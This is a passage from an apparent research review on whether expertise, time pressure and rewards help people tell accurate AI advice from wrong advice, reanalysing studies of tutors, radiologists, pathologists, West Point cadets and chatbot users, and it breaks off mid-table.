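This is almost exactly the pattern of the reluctant expert. The group averages give a d′ of 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the online participants, so the tutors were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Both groups leaned towards agreeing with the AI, but the tutors leaned less, with a c of −0.62 compared with −0.90 for the online participants. The averages for all four AI conditions give nearly the same result, with a d′ of 0.40 for the tutors and 0.41 for the online participants.

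Participants did not give a first answer, so the calculation measures agreement with the AI rather than acceptance of its advice. Each condition also had only four wrong suggestions. The two groups differed significantly in how often they were wrong with each kind of advice, but Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in how much AI assistance changed the groups' overall accuracy. The data therefore give no sign that tutors were better at telling right advice from wrong, but they can't rule out a small advantage.

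The tutors' reluctance was also easy to overcome. When the AI gave written reasons, they accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. They were wrong on 75.0% of the examples it misjudged, about the same as online participants who saw only its verdict, while their error rate on the examples it judged correctly fell to 15.6%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly reports that people required less evidence when an AI system recommended an answer, although their overall accuracy stayed about the same. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this.

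It is doubtful whether these tutors count as experts. They were 18 to 29 years old, with an average age of 22, while the online participants averaged 39. More importantly, without AI they scored slightly lower than the online participants, so we should not expect them to recognise more mistakes. They may have had a stronger sense of their own competence, though. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* studies this sense of competence, and defines experts as people who see themselves as experts. Chen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about that kind of expertise than about skill.

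### Experience among radiologists

Radiologists are a better test, because they do the task for a living and researchers can measure how well they do it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 working paper by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, reports an experiment in which professional radiologists read X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not improve their performance on average, although background information about the patient did.

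Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which is a form of reluctance. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although the predictions were based on the same image. This second mistake makes the AI's agreement seem more reassuring than it is. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analysed these data and reported a separate experiment, also found that people gave AI too little weight.

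Those averages don't show whether experienced radiologists were any different. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined this in 140 radiologists from the same experiment, who read chest X-rays and gave the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a fracture or a collapsed lung. The researchers measured how far the AI moved these probabilities towards or away from the reference answer. The effect ranged from 1.3 points worse for one radiologist to 1.4 points better for another.

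Experience did not predict who benefited from AI assistance. Yu and colleagues combined three traits to predict which of the 136 radiologists who had answered a survey would benefit more: having more than six years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, and having used AI tools before. The half predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the other half by 0.09. A perfect predictor would have produced a gap of 0.83 points between the halves. No single trait predicted the overall effect either.

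This counts against the idea that years of practice make radiologists much better at using AI. But experienced radiologists could still have rejected more advice, both right and wrong, without the results showing it. The AI helped so little on average that a radiologist who ignored half of its predictions would also have shown an effect close to zero. A small improvement in telling right advice from wrong could also have gone undetected.

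The radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference answer, but rose by 16.8 points when the AI was off by more than 80. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. Comparing experienced and inexperienced readers on the largest AI errors would directly test whether experience helps them do this, but there were only 371 readings with errors that large, compared with about 176,000 in which the AI was close.

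Yu and colleagues also tested whether radiologists' skill predicts how much AI improves their performance. Measuring both on the same cases is misleading, because a radiologist who happens to do badly without AI will seem both unskilled and especially helped by it. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same cases for both, each extra point of error without AI went with about a third of a point more improvement. When they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

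Martin (2026) returned to the question in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, using data from all 227 radiologists available from the experiment. He turned their probability estimates into yes-or-no diagnoses, of which 90.1% were correct without AI and 90.6% with it. He also measured calibration, the match between how confident a radiologist is and how often she is right. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of five points.

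| Difference between radiologists (one standard deviation) | Difference in improvement with AI |
|---|---|
| More accurate without AI, ignoring calibration | −0.34 points (p = 0.052) |
| More accurate without AI, at the same calibration | −0.69 points (p = 0.005) |
| Better calibrated, at the same accuracy | +0.49 points (p = 0.026) |

Among equally calibrated radiologists, the more accurate ones gained less from AI. They had less room to improve, so this doesn't necessarily mean they were reluctant to use it. Using advice well may depend more on calibration than on skill at reading X-rays, because people who know when they are likely to be wrong also know when to take advice.

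Martin's result adds to Yu and colleagues' finding more than it contradicts it. When he limited the analysis to 140 radiologists from a list supplied with the data, both relationships kept the same direction but were smaller and not significant. The calibration result also depends on how he measured calibration, since two other measures gave no significant relationship. He had not registered the analysis in advance, and calibration alone predicted nothing. Most importantly, improvement in accuracy still combines the benefit of right advice with the harm from wrong advice.

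### Knowing about AI

Some researchers expect knowledge of AI, like skill at the task, to help people tell right advice from wrong, because people who understand these systems should know when to doubt them. The best-known evidence comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining what they knew about it, how familiar they were with it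 and how much they had used it. The table gives the estimated chance that people changed their answer after AI advice.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rate at which people switched their answers first rose with AI background and then fell. Horowitz and Kahn read this as aversion to AI among people with the least background, over-reliance in the middle and appropriate reliance at the top. But people at the top switched even less than those at the bottom, 16% compared with 20%. Calling the lower rate appropriate reliance and the higher one aversion seems justified only if the people at the top switched in the right cases. The main outcome can't show whether they did, because it counts every change of answer,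 whether the advice was right or wrong.

The design also favours people who are reluctant to take advice. Advice that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question carries no information, so anyone who could beat chance unaided would have done best to ignore it. Participants had no way to know this, but someone who refused all advice would have scored as well as the task allowed without recognising a single mistake.

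Another result does suggest that experts can recognise wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn looked separately at people who had done badly in the practice rounds. The share of their changes that fixed an error rather than created one rose from around 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. However, few people had much background. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both questions about AI completely correctly, so the higher figure rests on a small and unusual group.

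People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since participants had seen how well they did. The score also measures skill, and the experiment can't separate the two. Better performers took less AI advice, but that could be because they recognised more of the mistakes or because they trusted themselves more.

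### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets had more of both kinds of expertise. They identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public, and scored much higher on AI background.

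Kahn and colleagues compared errors using only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The cadets did not follow right advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. The cadets appear to have been better at telling wrong advice from right, because they rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

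The first half of that comparison is convincing. Both percentages seem to be shares of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These figures probably still understate the gap, because only people who start out right can switch to a wrong answer. If each group started out right as often as during practice, the cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers after wrong advice and the public about 35%.

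The figures for right advice are much weaker evidence. If about half of the 516 trials came with right advice, the cadets left their answer unchanged in 229 of roughly 258. At their practice accuracy, they would already have given the same answer as the AI in about 199 of those 258 trials, which would leave only about 30 real rejections. Kahn and colleagues count all 229 as algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment. They conclude that both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice, and that military training had not made cadets more willing to accept right advice. Neither conclusion is reliable, because in most of the trials counted as rejections the person probably agreed with the AI.

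The cadets' other answers show signs of both patterns. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The public made almost no distinction between the two. The cadets therefore distinguished between advisers, though this is different from recognising which of an adviser's suggestions are wrong. They were also more sceptical of AI in general, which might make them reluctant to accept any AI advice. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned the other way.

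Knowledge does not clearly explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice either. When the advice was wrong, only attendance at West Point predicted who followed it, not AI background or practice score. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They had volunteered through a course, most were men, and all were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They took part in 2025, three years after the public and well after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

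### Counting right and wrong advice separately

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why researchers need both counts. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict. Others also saw its separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications, with an explanation of each.

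| | AI's verdict only | With assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct answers | 61.8% | 66.9% |

With the extra information, people accepted more advice, both right and wrong. Their accuracy rose by five points because the AI was usually right, so the gain doesn't show that they judged the advice better. The tutors, by contrast, lost accuracy by accepting less. Mishra and colleagues also found, in an analysis of wrong advice, that people with more car expertise overrode it more often. We can't tell whether those people recognised the errors without knowing whether they also overrode more right advice.

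*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned that the tool was reliable or had stopped checking.

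To settle the question, a study would need to report how often people at each skill level accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Researchers would need to measure skill on separate cases without AI, as Yu and colleagues did, instead of relying on job titles or years of experience. They would also need to record each person's first answer and count only the cases where it differed from the AI's, so that people who already agreed with right advice would not appear to have rejected it.

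Such a study would have to be large, because experts rarely need correcting. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and its errors are unrelated to those of its users. An expert who is right 90% of the time will disagree with it in 26 cases, but the AI will be right in only 8 of them, so the expert has only 8 chances to accept a useful correction. Someone who is right 70% of the time will disagree with it in 38 cases, and the AI will be right in 24.

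The same numbers show why researchers should compare d′ as well as the two acceptance rates. The AI is right in 31% of the expert's disagreements with it and in 63% of the less skilled person's, so the expert has good reason to be more reluctant to accept its advice. She may reject more right advice than the less skilled person and still be using the AI sensibly. Experts recognise wrong advice if d′ rises with measured skill, but only take less advice if c alone rises.

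## Does a deadline make people accept more wrong suggestions?

Even an expert who can recognise a wrong suggestion needs time to examine it, so a deadline may well let more AI errors through. That would not necessarily mean people had become more willing to accept bad advice. A deadline can make people worse at the task itself, with or without AI. It can lead them to give more weight to all advice, right or wrong. Or it can lead them to accept more wrong advice while treating right advice as before.

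The table shows each effect separately in 1,000 hypothetical yes-or-no cases. The AI gets 800 of them right. Without a deadline, people's first answers are right 80% of the time. When the AI contradicts them, they switch to its answer 60% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong.

| What the deadline does | Wrong final answers | Final answers that repeat the AI's mistake | Right answers given up after wrong advice |
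|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 152 | 88 | 48 |
| Lowers the accuracy of first answers to 65% | 221 | 109 | 39 |
| Raises switching to 75% after right advice and 45% after wrong advice | 152 | 112 | 72 |
| Raises switching to 45% after wrong advice only | 176 | 112 | 72 |

People accept about the same number of extra AI mistakes in all three cases. But people who have only become less accurate give up fewer right answers, because they start with fewer. People who give more weight to all advice make no more mistakes overall, because the extra right advice they accept makes up for the extra wrong advice. People get worse at telling right advice from wrong only in the last row. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting only the AI mistakes people accept under a deadline.

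### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

The most detailed evidence from professionals comes from pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work with such samples, including 25 pathologists. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too few cells in the sample come from the tumour. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye because counting takes too long, and they often disagree.

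Each participant judged the 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with AI help. The AI was a real cell-detection program that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. It showed its estimate and examples of the cells it had identified, and participants could also display a coloured dot on every cell it had found.

In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the experiment, explains that the fastest person in a pilot test took about ten seconds per image. The image blurred when three-quarters of the time had passed, but participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

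The researchers counted negative consultations by treating an estimate as right if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They used 25% because one method of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. The table also gives a reliance score, from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). The last row comes from a third paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024).

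| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance score, all estimates with AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance score in those cases | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The AI made the experts more accurate overall. The countdown made them less accurate when they worked alone. It appeared to lower their accuracy by less when they had the AI, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

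Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made negative consultations more severe but not more frequent. Both findings rest on 38 cases. The rate was 19 in 280 both with and without the countdown. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the true difference could be about four percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a rise from 7% to 11% under the countdown. Average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points, but the margin of error on that rise is roughly 13 points either way, so it could be due to chance. The researchers had too few cases for their usual tests and gave only descriptive figures.

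The 7% rate is also a share of all estimates made with AI. None of the three papers reports how many times an expert was right at first and then received wrong advice. If there were 100 such cases, the experts gave up their right answer in 38% of them, and if there were 200, in 19%. The experts may also have had fewer right first answers to give up under the countdown. If 110 of the 200 cases had occurred without the countdown and 90 with it, 19 reversals in each condition would mean rates of 17% and 21%. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that Goddard found in earlier medical studies, but those figures are also shares of all cases.

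Some of the reversals probably had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 22% one day may estimate 28% two weeks later without any advice, which is enough to cross the threshold. Since the experts working alone were off by about 14 points on average, this could have happened often. The participants never repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell how many of the 38 reversals would have happened anyway, or how many of the 29 changes from a wrong answer to a right one after right advice. Rosbach and colleagues have published their data, so a useful next step would be to count how often experts crossed the threshold after the AI had agreed with them. In the Swedish eardrum experiment, participants abandoned a right answer in 9% of such cases.

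### More weight on the AI, or less steady estimates?

The best evidence that the countdown changed how the pathologists used the AI is the rise in the reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant. The score divides the distance from the first estimate to the final one by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

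Ordinary variation in an expert's estimates between sittings also affects this score. Suppose she first estimates 40%, and two weeks later the AI suggests 50%. She ignores it, looks at the image again and settles on 46%, which still gives her a score of 6 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. Larger random changes generally produce higher scores, so a countdown that makes estimates less steady could raise the score even if it doesn't make people rely more on the advice.

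Rosbach and colleagues also used regression to estimate how much weight experts gave to their first estimate and to the AI's in their final answers. With the countdown, the weight on the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50, and the weight on the AI's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. This method avoids some of the reliance score's faults, but an expert who ignored the AI would still appear to give it some weight, because her new estimate and the AI's would both be close to the true percentage. The countdown also made first estimates less accurate and therefore poorer predictors of the second ones, which alone would shift some of the apparent weight to the AI.

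Even if the experts did lean on the AI more, they may have been right to. When two estimates have independent errors, the best weight for the advice is the person's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors. If the AI were exactly as accurate as an expert without a countdown, it would deserve a weight of 0.5. The countdown raised the experts' own error by 13%, from 13.55 to 15.29 points, and the best weight for the same AI would then be

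1.13² / (1.13² + 1²) = 0.56

This is an increase of 0.06, the same as the increase in the reliance score. The match is partly luck, since the AI's true accuracy may have been different, but an increase of this size is not evidence that people were careless.

The experts gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Chance would produce part of this gap even if the experts could not tell good advice from bad. When someone's first estimate is far from the truth, a second attempt will usually be closer to it, and therefore closer to an accurate AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues did not report these weights separately for images with and without the countdown, so it is unclear whether the extra weight given to the AI under the countdown went mainly to good advice or to bad.

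### Confirmation and experience under the countdown

Rosbach and colleagues expected hurried experts to rely more on what they already believed, and so to be more easily misled by an AI that shared their mistake. They tested this on 216 cases in which the final estimate was off by more than five points and the first estimate, the AI's and the final one were all too high or all too low. The closer the AI's estimate was to an expert's first one, the closer her final estimate was to the AI's. For every ten points between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about six points from the AI's (a coefficient of 0.61).

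But people with no preference for agreeable advice would produce the same result. Someone who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI leaves 61% of the gap, whether the gap is 5 points or 50. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this and compared two further groups of cases. When the AI was within 15 points of an expert's mistaken first estimate, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's own had a weight of 0.25. When the AI was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident when the AI was closer, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

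This is better evidence of confirmation, but it is still not strong. When two estimates are close, it is hard to tell which one a person followed. The 0.60 also has a standard error of 0.17, and the researchers selected the close cases partly by outcome, because they required the final answer to be wrong in the same direction as the AI.

Under the countdown, the coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.56, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as weaker confirmation bias. They suggest that hurried experts accept the AI's answer whether or not it agrees with their own. But the coefficient would fall by the same amount if experts simply moved 35% of the way towards the AI's answer without the countdown and 44% of the way with it, so weaker confirmation bias and greater reliance on the AI may be the same change. The fall is also small enough to be chance, given standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05.

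More experienced participants relied less on advice. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four experience bands (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, and over 15), and the reliance score fell by 0.06 with each band (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). From the lowest band to the highest, that is a difference of 0.18, three times the increase under the countdown. But only two participants were in the lowest band, and experienced pathologists may score lower partly because their estimates vary less from one sitting to the next. The score also counts reliance on both good and bad advice, so experts may simply take less advice of either kind. The analysis left out the countdown, so it can't show whether experience protects people more or less when they are in a hurry.

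### Reasoning problems with a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Anyone who doubts the first answer can check it with a little arithmetic.

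In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven problems without a time limit. Two-thirds of them could consult the chatbot GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. This group opened the chat for slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those who could use it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly.

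Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% overstates how much of the error the chatbot caused, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered participants' accuracy by 14.3 points. People opened the faulty chat 52.8% of the time, and it could affect their answers only when they did, so the loss in those cases was still large, at about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

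The second experiment added a deadline. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each problem and the rest had no limit. Everyone could use the chatbot on every problem except one, which was randomly placed and served as a baseline. In the table, frequent users are people who opened the chat at least twice.

| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
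| Followed wrong advice after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct on the problem without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on all problems with AI available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Frequent users correct when the AI was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users correct when the AI was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The deadline hardly changed how often people followed wrong advice, and if anything they followed it slightly less. Accuracy fell sharply, but by similar amounts without AI (14 points) and with it (13 points), so most of the drop came from people getting worse at the problems themselves. For frequent users, wrong advice cut the odds of a correct answer to about a quarter of the baseline odds, both with the deadline (0.28 times) and without it (0.25 times).

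Timeouts complicate this interpretation. Shaw and Nave counted late answers as wrong. If they also counted them as failures to follow the advice, the time limit would have automatically lowered the rates of following both right and wrong advice. In that case, if hypothetically a tenth of the people who opened the chat ran out of time, 75% of the others would have followed right advice and 80% would have followed wrong advice. The first rate would be lower and the second higher than in the group without a limit, so the deadline would have made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

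A pooled analysis of Shaw and Nave's experiments gives some support to the idea that time pressure makes people accept more wrong suggestions. It covered cases where people opened the chat and received a wrong answer. Under time pressure, people rejected the answer and solved the problem in only 6.2% of these cases, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure. In another 13.8%, they did not adopt the AI's answer but still got the problem wrong. In the remaining 80%, they followed the wrong advice. The figure reported for the second experiment was lower, at 72.3%, and different handling of timeouts may explain the gap. The odds of following wrong advice rather than successfully rejecting it were about three times as high under time pressure, but the confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true increase could be negligible or very large.

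People in the second experiment were poor at telling right advice from wrong even without a time limit. Their d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier for the tutors, was only 0.19 without the limit and −0.14 with it, calculated from how often they followed right and wrong advice. The deadline's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.10), so it is unclear whether the deadline made people less discriminating. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice, and the deadline did not noticeably change that relationship.

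### Logic puzzles with advice before or after an answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest sign that a deadline can make people accept more wrong advice. Participants acted as doctors to sick aliens, each with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine treated the most symptoms. All the information was on the screen, so participants needed no medical knowledge. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the rest of the time. It also named a symptom that supported its choice.

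In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had a timer recommending at most 60 seconds per puzzle, but they could take longer. Participants scored one point for choosing the best medicine and half a point for the second-best. Over-reliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

| | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Average score, no timer | Average score, timer |
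|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | n/a | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 41% | 59% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| AI's suggestion shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The timer raised over-reliance by 18 points when people saw the suggestion immediately and by 8 points when they had to answer first. The researchers describe the smaller increase as marginal. With the timer, people took 41 seconds per puzzle if they saw the suggestion immediately and 55 seconds if they answered first. Without it, both groups took nearly 80 seconds. The timer did not raise over-reliance in another group, which received a random mix of no help, immediate suggestions and delayed ones. That group's over-reliance was already 50% without the timer and was 44% with it.

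Part of the 18 points may come from people getting worse at the puzzles. Someone in a hurry might choose the second-best medicine even without advice, which would look like following an AI that recommended it. People working alone lost 15 points of accuracy under the timer. Swaroop and colleagues do not report how often people without AI chose the medicines that the AI would have wrongly recommended, which is the baseline needed to measure this effect. They also do not report how often people followed the AI's best recommendations, so the increase could reflect more reliance on all advice.

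Relying on the AI more was also a reasonable response to the timer. People with immediate suggestions lost only 3 points of accuracy under time pressure, and their advantage over people without AI grew from 11 points to 23. They accepted more of the AI's errors but made fewer of the mistakes that hurried people make on their own.

An earlier experiment with 159 people found a smaller rise in over-reliance on immediate suggestions, from 51% to 56%, which was not statistically significant. Each person had a timer in alternate five-minute blocks, and after the first timed block, people kept up the faster pace even without the timer. The pathologists also worked both with and without a countdown, so if they kept up a faster pace too, their experiment would understate the effect of time pressure.

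### Why the results differ

Earlier research on automated aids was also divided. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated drone task, with an automated aid that was either very reliable or unreliable. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was reliable and worsened them when it was not. One would expect this pattern if they gave more weight to all advice. The researchers saw time pressure as a possible remedy for people who ignore good systems. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), for the same increase in dependence.

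They cite *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) for the opposite result, that people rely less on decision aids when time is short. In its two experiments, participants searched X-rays of luggage with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment.

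One likely reason for the disagreement is that a deadline can only remove checks that people would otherwise have made. In the logic puzzles, a person could confirm fairly quickly that the AI's medicine was acceptable, but had to work through the other rules to see whether there was a better one. People without a timer had enough time to do this, and the timer made it harder. The reasoning problems were also easy to check, but people who opened the chat followed about three-quarters of its wrong answers even with unlimited time, so the deadline had few checks to remove. People were able to check these answers, since they rejected more of the wrong ones in a third experiment that offered rewards and feedback. The pathologists could not have counted the cells in any reasonable time, and estimated by eye with or without the countdown.

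The time it takes to use the advice also matters. The pathology program showed a number that takes about a second to read. To use the chatbot, people had to open it, ask a question and read the reply, all within the 30 seconds they had for the problem. This may be why they opened it slightly less often under the limit and followed correct advice less. By contrast, Boussemart, Donmez and Las Fargeas (2010), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, found that people planning simulated missile strikes used the automation more often when time was short. It could match missiles to missions, so using it saved work. This finding doesn't show that the planners accepted more bad advice, and they did not significantly change their overall strategy.

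The effect of a deadline may also depend on when time runs short. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and others that separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's. Less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance. Less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance, presumably because people kept the answer they already had. Swaroop and colleagues also describe work by Rastogi and others in which people with more time moved further from the AI's answer and made more use of their own knowledge. A deadline can therefore lead people to keep an answer they have already formed, or to accept the AI's if they have no other.

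Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion seems to help some more than others. People who over-relied in the first half of Swaroop and colleagues' experiment usually did so in the second half too. Among the half of participants who over-relied most, those under time pressure scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the suggestion at once and 70% when they had to answer first. For the other half, answering first mostly took extra time without improving accuracy. This comparison was exploratory and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

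If deadlines affect people mainly by stopping them from checking, they could harm experts more than novices, because experts' checks are more likely to catch an error. The rule for when a check is worthwhile leads to the same prediction. But experts may also recognise a mistake in a second or two, in which case a deadline would harm them less than novices. None of these experiments compared experts and novices on the same wrong advice with and without a time limit, so they do not show which effect is larger.

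## Do people check when checking is cheap or rewarded?

Deadlines make checking harder. Researchers have also tried to encourage checking by paying people for right answers and by putting sources or a search button next to the AI's answer. If people skip checking because it takes too much time or effort, both changes should make them reject more wrong advice while still accepting right advice. If they instead defer to the AI, many will still not check, like the Greek teachers who did not correct a wrong mark.

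### Paying for right answers

In the maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced over-reliance. Shaw and Nave tested rewards in their third experiment, using the same kind of reasoning problems and chatbot as before. They paid some participants for each problem they solved and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among those without pay and feedback. The chatbot's right answers added to the gains from pay and feedback, so people had not simply become suspicious of it.

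This favours the cost account over the view that people cannot recognise these errors, although people still failed to reject more than half of the wrong answers. However, Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately. Pay gives people a reason to check, but feedback also teaches them that the chatbot makes mistakes, because anyone who copies a wrong answer immediately learns that it was wrong. The deference account predicts that people would then check more too. An experiment with four groups (pay, feedback, both and neither) could show how much each contributed.

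In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) changed the reward without adding feedback. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice from an AI system that was wrong half the time, and gave a final answer. They always earned $0.50 for a right answer. For a third of the reviews, they also lost $0.80 for a wrong one, which raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30.

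With the penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they did not get better at rejecting wrong advice. The share of right first answers they kept after wrong advice fell by about 6% among people who saw no explanation and by 8% among those who saw one written by ChatGPT. It did not change among those who saw the words that had influenced the AI. The type of pressure did not significantly predict this share, so both falls may be due to chance.

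The cost account predicts this extra effort, but the effort achieved little because people can barely tell the genuine reviews in this collection from the fake ones. Unaided, they are right only 55% of the time, so a person who relies on their own judgment gains about five percentage points over an AI system that is right half the time. With $1.30 at stake, that gain is worth 6.5 cents, or about 12 seconds' pay at the $20 an hour that Haduong and Smith guaranteed. A reward can make people check more carefully, but it can't give them the knowledge they need to spot errors. The experiment compared a larger reward with a smaller one, so it does not show what happens when people have nothing to gain from being right.

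### Saying "I don't know"

People who cannot check an answer can still avoid a mistake by declining to give one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say "I don't know". Some could ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, for help, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong. Access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second.

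The other three experiments added pay for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". The table gives the results for the 843 people in the third of these five studies' main designs, in which paid participants saw a reminder of the rule at every question. The last column is what remains after the other two.

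| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no pay | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, pay | 41% | 27% | 32% |
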